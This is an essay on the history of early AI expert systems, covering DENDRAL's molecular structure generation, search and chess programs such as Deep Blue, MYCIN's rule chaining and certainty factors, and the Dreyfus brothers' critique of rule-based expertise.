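# DENDRAL, Deep Blue and the limits of calculative rationality

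## Rules, search and the idea of a machine expert

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, used the term "calculative rationality" for reasoning that picks out the separate facts of a situation and then applies rules or theories to them. From the 1960s to the 1990s, many of the best-known successes of artificial intelligence (AI) came from programs that worked roughly this way. DENDRAL, which a group at Stanford University began in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, also from Stanford, advised doctors on treating infections. XCON checked and completed customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. The Dreyfus brothers accepted that such programs solved certain kinds of problem, but denied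 that human experts work this way. They also argued that a society that trusts only calculative rationality will eventually lose its experts.

### Symbols, rules and the engine that applies them

Suppose a car will not start. To describe the problem to a computer, a programmer first needs symbols, which are patterns in the machine's memory that stand for things, such as ENGINE-SILENT, HEADLIGHTS-DIM or BATTERY-FLAT. The choice of pattern is arbitrary, so BATTERY-FLAT could just as well be X17. Brey (2001) explains in *Hubert Dreyfus*, a study of the philosopher's work, that a computer processes a symbol by its form and that the symbol's meaning plays no direct part.

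Production rules are instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude or do this". One rule might be "if the engine is silent and the headlights are dim, conclude that the battery is flat", and another might be "if the battery is flat, have a garage fit a new one". The rules and the facts of the case make up the knowledge base. A separate, general procedure called the inference engine compares the facts with the "if" part of each rule, adds the conclusion of any rule that matches, and repeats. It can combine these two rules to get from a silent engine and dim headlights to calling a garage, although no single rule links them.

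Keeping the two parts separate lets a programmer change one without changing the other. If the programmer replaces the rules about cars with rules about boilers, the same engine will diagnose boilers. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), looking back on the project in *DENDRAL*, claim that its programs were the first to have a separate knowledge base of this kind. An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge taken from specialists and stored apart from the code that applies it.

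### Why nobody can try everything

The parent's problem is harder than the two rules suggest, because every stage offers choices, such as ringing a garage, asking a neighbour, looking under the bonnet or walking. Each choice opens up others, and the whole branching set of possibilities is called a search tree. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described its growth in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). With B branches at each point and a depth of D steps, the tree grows as B^D. Ten options at each of six steps make a million sequences, nearly all of them useless.

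Any program that works by going through possibilities is threatened by the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in their number as the search goes deeper. Chess is the usual illustration because the counting is easy. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County put the average number of legal moves at about 35, against about 6.4 in checkers. Programmers measure depth in plies, one ply being one move by one player. Four plies lead to 35^4 = 1,500,625 positions, and eight lead to about 2.25 trillion. A machine that examines a million positions a second would finish the four-ply search in a second and a half, but would need 26 days for eight plies and about 87 years for ten. A computer 35 times as fast could search only one ply deeper in the same time.

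The mathematician Claude Shannon had done the sum for a whole game in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He assumed about 30 legal moves at each turn and 40 moves by each side, and arrived at 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, he wrote, the machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (His own figures give something nearer 10^106, not that it matters.)

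Programs can avoid searching every possibility in two ways, and most use both. One is to use heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of branches to examine but can be wrong. "Check the battery before you take the fuel pump apart" is a heuristic that usually works. The other is to stop the search early and estimate how good the position is. For chess, Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. It gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. It then subtracted the opponent's total from the player's, so having a rook against a bishop was worth two points.

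The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that the opponent will always pick the most damaging reply. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves. Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Shannon acknowledged that the scores were rough. He thought that probably any chess principle has counterexamples, and that a score is meaningless halfway through an exchange of queens, because one side is a queen ahead for only one ply.

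### From general problem solving to specific knowledge

Early AI researchers hoped that clever control of search would be enough to solve problems in any subject. The best-known attempt was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon (1958) described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. Its central technique, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and selects an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

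The parent's trouble with the car is a standard teaching example for GPS. In a small re-creation of the program by Kjellerstrand, based on a textbook by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, the child is at home and should be at school. Driving would remove that difference, but it requires a working car. A shop can install a battery, but only if it has been paid and told what is wrong. Telling the shop requires a telephone call, and the call requires a number. The resulting plan has six steps: look up the number, telephone the shop, tell it the problem, give it money, have it install the battery, and drive to school. The program does not have to search through a million sequences, but it can only combine actions that a programmer has listed, with their conditions and effects. It cannot propose taking the school bus, for example, unless someone has entered that action.

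GPS was also meant as psychology. Newell and Simon derived many of its mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud while they solved problems. This line of work led them to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be intelligent. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false.

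General methods gave disappointing results on real problems. The British mathematician James Lighthill, whose review of the field in the early 1970s Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), gave the combinatorial explosion as one general cause. DENDRAL's makers had meanwhile met the same problem on a smaller scale. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg report that their most general procedures could in principle handle any molecule in a very large class, but were too slow to be practical for any but small ones. Heuristics specialised for one family of compounds, the organic amines, ran up to thirty thousand times faster by their estimate. Specialisation also made the program's expertise narrow, so that it matched the best chemists on some families of molecules but performed "as a novice, or worse" on most of chemistry.

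This experience led to the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", as quoted by Lindsay and colleagues. With enough facts, methods and rules of thumb about its field, a system can perform well using even a simple inference procedure. The principle reversed the prevailing view that intelligence came from reasoning power, and it changed what AI researchers worked on. Feigenbaum and colleagues already suspected that the significant problem was learning how to acquire a specialist's heuristics.

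DENDRAL is good evidence for the principle in chemistry, though its makers concede that one success among many failures of general systems does not settle which approach is better. Chess provides evidence against it. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*, brute-force search (examining every move to a fixed depth) became very successful from the 1970s, thanks to alpha-beta, a technique for skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. This success contradicted the judgement of Newell and Simon, who noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches and thought brute force a much less promising route to good chess than it had once seemed. It also contradicted Shannon's preference for searching only plausible moves.

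The survey *Computer Chess and Search* treats a convincing playoff win by the chess machine Belle as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. It also describes the program Blitz, which at first discarded unpromising moves to reduce its search, though the saving was often not worth the risk. Its programmers stopped doing this once they could run it on a Cray supercomputer, and as Cray Blitz it won the 1983 world computer championship. Expert performance could therefore come from specific knowledge or, in a game with fixed rules and on fast enough hardware, from extensive search.

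### Where DENDRAL and Deep Blue belong

Computer scientists usually count DENDRAL as an expert system. The National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research* describes it as "a prototype for expert systems". Lindsay and colleagues, who include its principal makers, call it debatable whether DENDRAL was the first. They are sure only that it was the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning. They point out that Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems". Newell also saw strong links between DENDRAL and the older problem-solving programs, because a search through possible arrangements of atoms was central to it.

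Deep Blue was mainly a search machine, so calling it an expert system too, as some writers do, stretches the term. It examined enormous numbers of positions and used expert chess knowledge chiefly in the formula that scored them.

Even so, the two programs have much in common. Newell and Simon define a problem as a procedure that generates candidate solutions, paired with a test that recognises a good one. DENDRAL generated arrangements of atoms and tested them against laboratory data. Deep Blue generated legal moves and tested them by scoring the positions they led to. In both cases people had decided beforehand what could count as a possibility and what could count as a fact about it, such as a bond between two atoms or a rook on an open file, and had made the standards of better and worse explicit. Nobody has done this for the parent with the dead car. In Brey's similar example of keys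 locked inside a car, it may be unclear whether the goal is to recover the keys, drive the car or just get home, and a wire hanger lying in the street becomes relevant only while one is looking for a way in.

Because the two machines share that structure, a critic who denies that expertise consists of explicit operations on separate facts can object to both DENDRAL's rules and Deep Blue's scores. Brey, following Hubert Dreyfus, distinguishes two claims at issue here. The first is that human minds work by applying formal rules to symbols. The second is that formal rules can reproduce whatever people know how to do, however people do it. A chess machine that won every game it played would have no bearing on the first claim, but it would lend the second some support, at least for chess.

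### The Dreyfus brothers

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s when, according to Brey, his students told him that computers had made his theories of knowledge obsolete. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and through him RAND hired Hubert to assess the work of Newell and Simon. Hubert's report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", concluded that their approach to human intelligence was entirely misguided, and RAND released it in 1965 over the two men's objections. Hubert published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and the brothers, by then both professors at Berkeley, published *Mind Over Machine* in 1986.

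Dreyfus and Dreyfus's case depends on the difference between know-that and know-how. Know-that is knowledge one can state, such as the fact that dim headlights point to a flat battery or that a rook is worth five pawns. Know-how is the ability to do something, as when a mechanic hears the starter click and reaches for the jump leads. The dispute is over what know-how consists of. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Leibniz held that the unwritten skills of the trades were "at bottom just another theory", only more complex. DENDRAL's makers worked in much the same spirit when they turned a chemist's good judgement into specialised rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus take know-how to be "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases", with no procedural rules behind it. They suggest that a child who has played for years with water, sand and blocks may simply have learned to recognise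 typical cases and respond to them. If expert chemists are like that child, the rules they dictate to a programmer are not the skill they use at work.

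## How DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules

The chemists who dictated rules to DENDRAL's programmers were specialists in structure elucidation, which means working out how the atoms in a molecule connect. A list of the atoms is not enough to identify a molecule, because the same atoms can connect in different ways. Two carbons, six hydrogens and an oxygen can form ethanol, the alcohol in drinks (CH3–CH2–OH), or methyl ether, a gas (CH3–O–CH3). Chemists call such molecules isomers.

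Valence limits the possible structures, because a carbon atom forms four bonds, nitrogen three, oxygen two and hydrogen one. Even so, the number of isomers grows roughly exponentially with the number of carbons. A ring-free amine (a compound built around a nitrogen atom) has 8 possible structures with four carbons and 14,715,813 with twenty. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues report in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (1980) that such counts were often ten times what professional chemists had estimated.

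A chemist can use a mass spectrometer to choose among the isomers. The instrument fires electrons at a sample and breaks its molecules into fragments, many of them electrically charged. An electric field accelerates the charged fragments, and a magnetic field sorts them by mass, bending the paths of light fragments more than those of heavy ones. The result is a mass spectrum, a chart in which the height of the peak at each mass shows how common fragments of that mass were. The chemist then has to work out the structure of the whole molecule from its fragments.

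The pieces are hard to identify. An instrument that measures mass only to the nearest whole unit cannot distinguish a nitrogen atom (mass 14) from a carbon atom with two hydrogens (12 + 1 + 1). Fourteen hydrogens would also weigh 14, but valence rules that out. Molecules of the same compound also break in different places, some fragments break again, and several processes can produce the same peak.

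### From Mars to a chemist's laboratory

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, came to the problem through space research. In 1960 NASA asked him to set up an instrument laboratory, which later designed ways to test for life on Mars. A mass spectrometer was an obvious instrument to send, but Mars might hold compounds that no one had catalogued, so Lederberg wanted a way to identify a molecule from its spectrum alone. In 1964 he devised a procedure for listing every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms. He called it the dendritic algorithm, which gave DENDRAL its name.

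Lederberg, in *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*, admits that he had no idea how to turn the procedure into a computer program. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who arrived at Stanford in January 1965, had the opposite problem. He wanted to study how scientists get from data to hypotheses, and he needed a concrete task to study it on. When Lederberg described his algorithm, Feigenbaum thought at once of the part of a chess program that lists the legal moves. (DENDRAL never went to Mars. NASA had frozen the design of Viking, its first mission to land there, by 1970, before anyone had a computer fit for space that could run the program.)

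Bruce Buchanan joined the project in 1966. Lederberg waited until he had something to demonstrate before inviting a recognised authority, Carl Djerassi, a Stanford chemist known internationally for his work in mass spectrometry. Djerassi saw "how stupid the program was", as Lindsay and colleagues put it in their 1993 review, but also that it ran. The group immediately asked him, "What do you know about this problem that the program does not know?"

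Djerassi assigned specialists from his laboratory to answer questions, especially Alan Duffield, who worked with Buchanan almost daily. Researchers later called this transfer of expertise into a program "knowledge engineering". The work was slow, partly because much of the knowledge had never been written down in full, and the chemists themselves found it useful to try. Lederberg calls the process "unbelievably arduous". The group had a dozen new ideas at every weekly meeting, and each would take weeks to program and test. Buchanan eased the problem by moving the chemistry out of the program's procedures and into a separate table of rules, which was easier to edit.

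### Plan, generate and test

DENDRAL was a family of programs. The full version worked in three stages: a planner narrowed down the possible structures, a generator listed those that remained, and a predictor tested each one against the spectrum.

Lederberg's algorithm was the basis of the generator, which listed every permitted structure exactly once. If it missed any, a chemist could never be sure of having considered everything, and duplicates would waste time and might keep it from ever finishing. Lederberg gave every distinct structure a unique name, so that two drawings of the same molecule counted as one. This was fairly easy for molecules without rings. Rings took years longer, because a symmetrical ring has many equivalent descriptions, but the group eventually had a mathematical proof that the method was complete and free of duplicates.

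Two lists limit which structures the generator produces. GOODLIST holds pieces that the molecule must contain, and BADLIST holds pieces that it must not, including about twenty arrangements that are too unstable to exist in molecules without rings. For the amino acid threonine, valence alone allows 1,758 structures. BADLIST reduced these to 238 and the spectrum reduced them to two, and the program ranked the correct one first. It did less well with leucine, where about 10,000 structures fell to 3,275 and then to 288, with the correct one tied for second.

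The planner works from the spectrum before the generator starts. Its rules have the form "if these peaks are present, the molecule contains this piece", and each conclusion adds an item to GOODLIST. Physics was little help in writing these rules, because a physicist can calculate, with some effort, how a known molecule should break, but cannot run the calculation backwards to identify a molecule from its fragments. The project therefore asked specialists how they read spectra. Applying their knowledge early saves a lot of work. In Lederberg's deliberately trivial example, if a sample contains no nitrogen, it makes no sense to generate all the molecules with nitrogen and then cross them out one by one.

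The predictor works in the other direction, from a proposed molecule to its spectrum. One of its rules describes the McLafferty rearrangement, a well-known way for molecules to break. In plain words:

*If a carbon atom has a double bond to a neighbour and also has a chain of three more atoms attached, ending in a carbon, then move a hydrogen from the third atom of the chain to that neighbour, break the bond between the first and second atoms of the chain, and keep the piece containing the first.*

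For example, 2-pentanone, CH3–CO–CH2–CH2–CH3, has a mass of 86. The carbon with the double-bonded oxygen has three carbons to its right, so the rule applies. A hydrogen moves from the end of the chain to the oxygen, two carbons break off with four hydrogens (mass 28), and the remaining fragment has a mass of 58. The isomer 3-pentanone, CH3–CH2–CO–CH2–CH3, has only two carbons on each side, so the rule predicts no peak at 58. A peak there would favour 2-pentanone.

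The predictor applies every rule that fits the molecule, then applies the rules again to the resulting fragments. It compares the predicted spectrum with the laboratory spectrum and ranks the candidates by how well they match. In one version, a candidate lost points if the predictor predicted a significant peak that was missing from the real spectrum, but not if the real spectrum contained an unexplained peak, because nobody thought the rules were complete. The group tried several scoring formulas. Simple ones did about as well as complicated ones, and the quality of the chemical rules mattered much more than the choice of formula.

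A perfect planner would have made this last stage unnecessary, but many of the rules can only rule out complete molecules, and some tests take too long to run on more than a few candidates.

### How much chemistry the program needed

The earliest version used a very crude account of how molecules break, which the group called the zero-order theory. It assumes that every bond that can break will break, one at a time. This is nearly true of amino acids, because they lack long unbranched chains of carbon and hydrogen. The program's early success was partly luck, since the group had started with amino acids mainly because it already had their spectra from the Mars work.

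Djerassi was intrigued but thought the theory shallow. He proposed ketones as the next test because they were not very hard for a human specialist but would require the program to know much more chemistry. The group built some of his knowledge of ketones into a revised version. In the published results for twelve ketones, the program ranked the correct structure first every time, although in two cases another structure tied with it. For 4-nonanone, planning reduced 1,936 possible structures to four.

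Rules like these apply to one class of compounds, so someone has to supply new ones for each new class. For unfamiliar compounds the group used a half-order theory, which assumes that almost any bond can break, within some general limits. A single process can break at most three bonds, none of them double, triple or aromatic (the especially stable bonds in rings such as benzene) and no two at the same carbon. It can move at most two hydrogen atoms between fragments. These limits apply to nearly any molecule, but they let many wrong candidates through.

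A drawback of relying on specific knowledge, as the knowledge principle recommends, is the time it takes to work out that knowledge. Entering planning rules for a simple new class of molecules took minutes, but a chemist could need one or two weeks to decide what the rules should be. For complicated molecules such as the oestrogens, the work could take one or two months if the program itself needed changes.

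The most striking reduction in the published results also depended on a person. A twenty-carbon amine had 14,715,813 possible structures, which the mass spectrum narrowed to 1,284,792. Only one remained after someone supplied the number of methyl groups (CH3) in the molecule. A person had worked out that number by hand using nuclear magnetic resonance, a different laboratory technique. The generator could apply the number more thoroughly than any chemist could, but it had no way of finding it.

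### The CONGEN session

The group also offered the generator to chemists as a separate program called CONGEN, short for "constrained generation". Here the chemist does the planning, deducing facts about the molecule from whatever evidence is available and typing them in as constraints. Lindsay and colleagues print a session in which the unknown molecule has the formula C12H14O. They chose it to show how the program behaves and say it has no particular chemical interest. The chemist knows, or assumes, the following:

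- Five carbons form a ring, and one of them has a double bond to the oxygen (a keto group).
- The two ring carbons beside the keto group have three hydrogens between them.
- There are two carbon-carbon double bonds, whose carbons have four hydrogens in all, and no other double or triple bonds apart from the keto group.
- Double bonds do not alternate with single ones, and no carbon lying directly between two double bonds has a hydrogen.
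- Only two carbons have no hydrogen at all: the one in the keto group and one in a carbon-carbon double bond.
- There are no methyl groups and, by assumption, no rings of three or four atoms.

To save work, the chemist groups the known pieces into "superatoms", which the program temporarily treats as single atoms. The ring and its oxygen become a superatom called Z, and each carbon-carbon double bond becomes a V. Z contains five carbons and the two Vs contain four, which leaves three single carbons. Not counting hydrogens, the generator now has six units to connect instead of thirteen. It finds 18 ways to connect them that satisfy the constraints it can check at this stage.

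Each of these 18 partial structures shows which pieces connect to Z, but not where on the ring they attach. The next step puts the real ring back in place of Z, which raises the number of structures to 29.

Because of the constraints, one sketch can stand for several molecules and another for none. With three hydrogens beside the keto group, one neighbouring carbon has two of them and no room for anything else, while the other has one hydrogen and one bond to something outside the ring. Suppose Z connects to two pieces, A and B. Either piece can take that outside bond, and the other can go on either of the two ring carbons further away, so a single sketch can stand for four different molecules. Several of the 18 sketches yield no molecules because, once the ring is in place, the program can detect connections that break a rule, for instance by creating a ring of three or four atoms.

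The last step replaces each V with its two carbons, and the same thing happens on a smaller scale. If a V connects to three other pieces, two of them must attach to one carbon and the third to the other, which allows three arrangements. Some of these fail the remaining constraints, which leaves 47 structures that satisfy everything the chemist entered. The number rises because each step adds detail that the earlier sketches left out.

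The chemist still has to choose among them. Further laboratory work might supply another constraint to shorten the list. If the list is already short, Lindsay and colleagues suggest that "the chemist's stock of judgment and intuition that remains uncodified" may be enough for a good guess. They concede that CONGEN seldom narrowed a problem to a single structure. The chemist is also responsible for the constraints. If the molecule did contain a four-membered ring, the right answer would be missing from the 47, and the chemist could not tell this from the list.

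A later version, GENOA, made it somewhat easier to state a problem correctly. A chemist may know that a molecule contains two particular pieces without knowing whether they share any atoms. CONGEN required the chemist to treat each possible overlap as a separate problem, whereas GENOA worked through the overlaps itself. It also let the chemist inspect partly built structures, which CONGEN did not.

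### Meta-DENDRAL: rules from examples

Every new class of compounds needed rules, so the group tried to automate writing them. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg point out in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL* that the existing program used a scientific theory but did not form one. Their new program, Meta-DENDRAL, was a first attempt to form one. It took molecules with known structures, together with their spectra, and looked for rules connecting the two.

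First the program goes through each molecule and lists the breaks that could explain each peak. Then it looks for what those breaks have in common, starting with the most general rule possible, that any bond breaks, and adding one feature at a time, such as the type of atom next to the bond. It keeps a more specific rule if the rule predicts fewer fragments per molecule and still applies to at least half of the molecules. The new rule must also cover as many molecules as the rule it came from, unless that rule was far too general. The result is a rough set of perhaps 25 to 100 rules, many of them overlapping.

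A final stage merges, tightens and loosens these rules, and typically leaves 8 to 12. It scores each rule with the formula

I × (P + U − 2N),

where P is the number of times the spectra contain evidence for the rule, U is the number of times no other rule explains that evidence, N is the number of times the rule applies but the evidence is missing, and I is the average strength of the supporting peaks. One published rule had P = 21, U = 12, N = 3 and I = 5.01, for a score of 5.01 × 27, or about 135. A failed prediction counts double, so a rule that simply predicts everything scores badly.

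The group first checked whether the program could rediscover known chemistry. From the spectra of eleven amines, it produced five rules that accounted for 84 percent of the total signal. Chemists already knew the processes behind all five. From the spectra of ten oestrogens, it produced eight rules. Five matched rules in the chemical literature that nobody had given the program, and the other three described plausible ways the molecules could break.

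The program then worked on the ketoandrostanes, a family of steroids that can be classed by their number of keto groups. Nobody had published rules covering a whole class. The program produced eight rules for compounds with one keto group, eight for those with two and ten for those with three, and the results appeared in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. It had found regularities that were new to chemists, and from few examples, since the rules for two keto groups came from nine of the 55 possible compounds.

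In their 1980 book, Lindsay and colleagues describe testing how well the rules identified molecules by using them to pick the correct structure out of all the possible ones. The rules for one keto group singled out only two compounds and ranked the others anywhere from second place to last place. With two keto groups, three of nine compounds came first out of 55, and the rest came between third and sixteenth. With three, the correct structure came between third and twentieth out of 165. The program seems to have derived its rules from these same compounds, which would make this an easy test.

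The program also depended on people for its vocabulary. They had specified that molecules consist of atoms and bonds, that spectra come from breaking bonds, and which features of a bond's surroundings might matter. Its makers described the result as a scratch on the surface of the problem of learning from examples.

### What chemists did with it

In the foreword to the 1980 book, Djerassi argued that DENDRAL was extraordinarily important because a structural chemist, unlike one who designs ways of making molecules, has to be able to claim to have considered every possible structure. The book described chemists around the world using CONGEN in current research, on problems ranging from insect secretions to compounds in the body fluids of patients with suspected genetic disorders.

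By 1993, assessments of DENDRAL had become more modest. Lindsay and colleagues still judged that the full system rivalled non-expert chemists on the classes of compounds its knowledge covered, and that CONGEN and GENOA had been useful to the project's own members. But the programs' effect on organic chemistry had been "quite limited". Stanford had licensed them to a software company, few laboratories had ever used the whole system, and most chemists had probably never heard of it. DENDRAL no longer ran as a single package, though drug companies used some of its parts, such as the methods for searching a library of compounds for a particular substructure.

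Part of the trouble was that CONGEN helped with too narrow a range of problems. If it produced only a few candidates, the chemist could probably have managed without it. If it produced a thousand or more, the problem was still practically unsolved. Its makers thought it made an important contribution only when it left about a dozen to a hundred. Experts wanted help with the largest and hardest molecules, which it could not handle, while people with routine problems could often look the compound up in a library of spectra. The makers also blamed expense, the time needed to learn the system, and an attitude they summed up as "Machines can't think; that's my job". They suspected, too, that chemists did not consider a complete list of possibilities essential, despite what Djerassi had written.

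An informal check of about a dozen published papers may help to explain this. The group gave DENDRAL the constraints reported in each paper and looked for structures that the chemist had missed. DENDRAL often found some, but additional experimental data showed that the chemist's answer was right in every case except one. In that case, the chemist agreed that a few of the alternatives he had overlooked might be correct.

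DENDRAL's developers took this as a reason to run such checks before publication. It is also evidence about the chemists, who nearly always had the right structure even though their stated constraints allowed several. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge that the chemists may have used knowledge they did not report, or that would have been hard to express in DENDRAL's constraint language. The Dreyfus brothers, who denied that expertise consists of applying stated rules, would expect such a gap between what experts state and what they know. A dozen papers is a small sample, though, and chemists tend to publish the structures they are already sure of.

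DENDRAL's makers did not claim to have captured everything a chemist knows. They wrote that much of a scientist's knowledge is intuitive and cannot readily be formalised, and that their programs were useful because chemists could still apply this knowledge while a computer did the listing and cross-checking. They also concluded that helping people solve problems is a more realistic aim for a program than replacing them. Users resist assistance less. Automating the whole task may also cost more than it is worth, and certainly delays any benefit. DENDRAL influenced AI far more than chemistry, and Buchanan carried its production rules over into its successor, MYCIN.

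## How MYCIN and XCON chained their rules, and what the rules cost to keep

MYCIN gave advice on blood infections and later on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed XCON, first called R1, for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780, a computer that filled several cabinets, and worked out which parts were missing and where each part should go.

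MYCIN and XCON both used production rules, as DENDRAL had, but ran them in opposite directions. MYCIN chained backward, starting from a possible conclusion and looking for facts that would support it, while XCON chained forward, starting from the facts of a customer's order and adding whatever followed from them.

### Backward from a diagnosis

Suppose MYCIN is considering whether a patient has tuberculous meningitis. Three simplified, made-up rules are enough to show the method:

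- If the patient has meningitis and the illness came on slowly, there is evidence that the cause is tuberculosis.
- If the patient has a stiff neck or seizures, there is evidence of meningitis.
- If the patient had headaches for a week or more before coming to hospital, the illness came on slowly.

The inference engine starts with the tuberculosis rule because it is testing that rule's conclusion. It must first establish whether the patient has meningitis, so it turns to the rule about stiff necks. No rule can determine whether a neck is stiff, so the program prompts the doctor for the answer. If the answer is yes, the engine moves on to how the illness began, finds the rule about headaches, and asks how long they have lasted. It then uses the answers to work back up the chain to the original hypothesis. If the doctor had reported neither a stiff neck nor seizures, the engine would have dropped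 this line of reasoning without asking about headaches.

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes MYCIN as tracing each unknown condition back through other rules until it reaches data about the patient. This suits medicine because facts about patients take effort to collect, and the doctor only has to answer questions that bear on a diagnosis under consideration. MYCIN could also justify its recommendation if the doctor asked.

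### Certainty factors

A week of headaches suggests tuberculosis but does not prove it. Each MYCIN rule therefore carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that measured how strongly the rule's conditions supported its conclusion. Edward Shortliffe, then a doctoral student, developed the scheme with Bruce Buchanan in the mid-1970s, after months of reading in statistics and the philosophy of science. An encyclopedia article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, describes it as the standard way of managing uncertainty in rule-based systems.

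If a condition was itself uncertain, the engine multiplied. A rule with a factor of 0.7 that depended on a condition with a factor of 0.8 gave its conclusion 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If two rules supported the same conclusion, the engine combined their factors a and b as

a + b × (1 − a).

With factors of 0.7 and 0.4, this gives 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.3 to certainty, and the second closes four tenths of it. The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.82. No number of supporting rules can push the total above 1.

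This is reasonable if the two rules rest on separate evidence. But suppose the first applies because the patient has had headaches for a week, and the second because the patient has had "neurological symptoms" for a week. If the only such symptom is the headache, the second rule adds no evidence and the answer should still be 0.7, but the formula gives 0.82. Five rules with a factor of 0.4 each, all describing that same headache in different words, would together give 0.92.

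Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that a certainty factor can be read as a rescaled likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. One rescaling that fits MYCIN's formula is 1 − 1/L, where L is the ratio. A factor of 0.7 then corresponds to a ratio of about 3.33, and 0.4 to about 1.67. Multiplying the ratios gives 5.56, and 1 − 1/5.56 is 0.82, the same answer as before.

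Multiplying likelihood ratios is only valid if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both among patients who have the disease and among those who do not. If one in ten similar patients has tuberculous meningitis, a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 3.33 raises the probability from 10 percent to 27 percent. Counting the headache again as a second piece of evidence raises it to 38 percent, though nobody has learned anything new about the patient. (A certainty factor of 0.82 is therefore very different from a probability of 82 percent.)

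Heckerman found a second requirement, that the network of rules must form a tree. If a single finding feeds two lines of reasoning that later meet, the program counts it twice. He concluded that real applications rarely satisfy these assumptions. A later paper, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, sets out the limits of the model and recommends belief networks instead. These are diagrams of which facts depend on which others, with probabilities attached, so a programmer can record that two symptoms are closely related. They overcome many of the problems with certainty factors, although someone still has to supply the links and the probabilities.

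### Ten patients and eight evaluators

MYCIN could still have given good advice. Choosing a drug may not require very accurate numbers, as long as the program accounts for the dangerous possibilities. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the advice itself in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a study first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose ten past meningitis patients from a county hospital, all of them hard to diagnose. The researchers summarized each case in detail up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program. They gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. All eight could consult any books and take as long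 as they wanted. Counting MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions for each patient.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription or that one prescriber was a computer program. An earlier evaluation of MYCIN, on blood infections, had not hidden this, which made its results hard to interpret. Each specialist first wrote down their own treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" covers the first two ratings.

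| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases that most evaluators accepted, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
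| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, against an average of 55.5 percent for the faculty. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors covered every treatable organism, but partly by prescribing more drugs. They used two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, and in the three cases where most evaluators did not approve of its prescription, it had prescribed penicillin alone. Penicillin would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually found, but most evaluators wanted wider cover in two of the cases, and in the third they split four to four.

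MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. The evaluators also disagreed with each other, so even a very good prescription could lose votes. The result is still strong, because three of the faculty members were expert enough to have been evaluators, and MYCIN did at least as well as they did under blind conditions.

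Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN did well because it contained more detail about meningitis than most physicians knew, because it never left out a rare disease, and because its makers kept it up to date. In one case the right treatment was a new drug combination reported only in recent specialist journals, and MYCIN included it because someone had added it. Someone also has to add each newly reported side effect of an antibiotic. The program's advantage over a textbook depended on people continuing this work.

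In the test, MYCIN received written summaries, so someone else had already examined the patients and decided what to record. Because every patient had meningitis, the study could not show how the program would handle a patient with something else.

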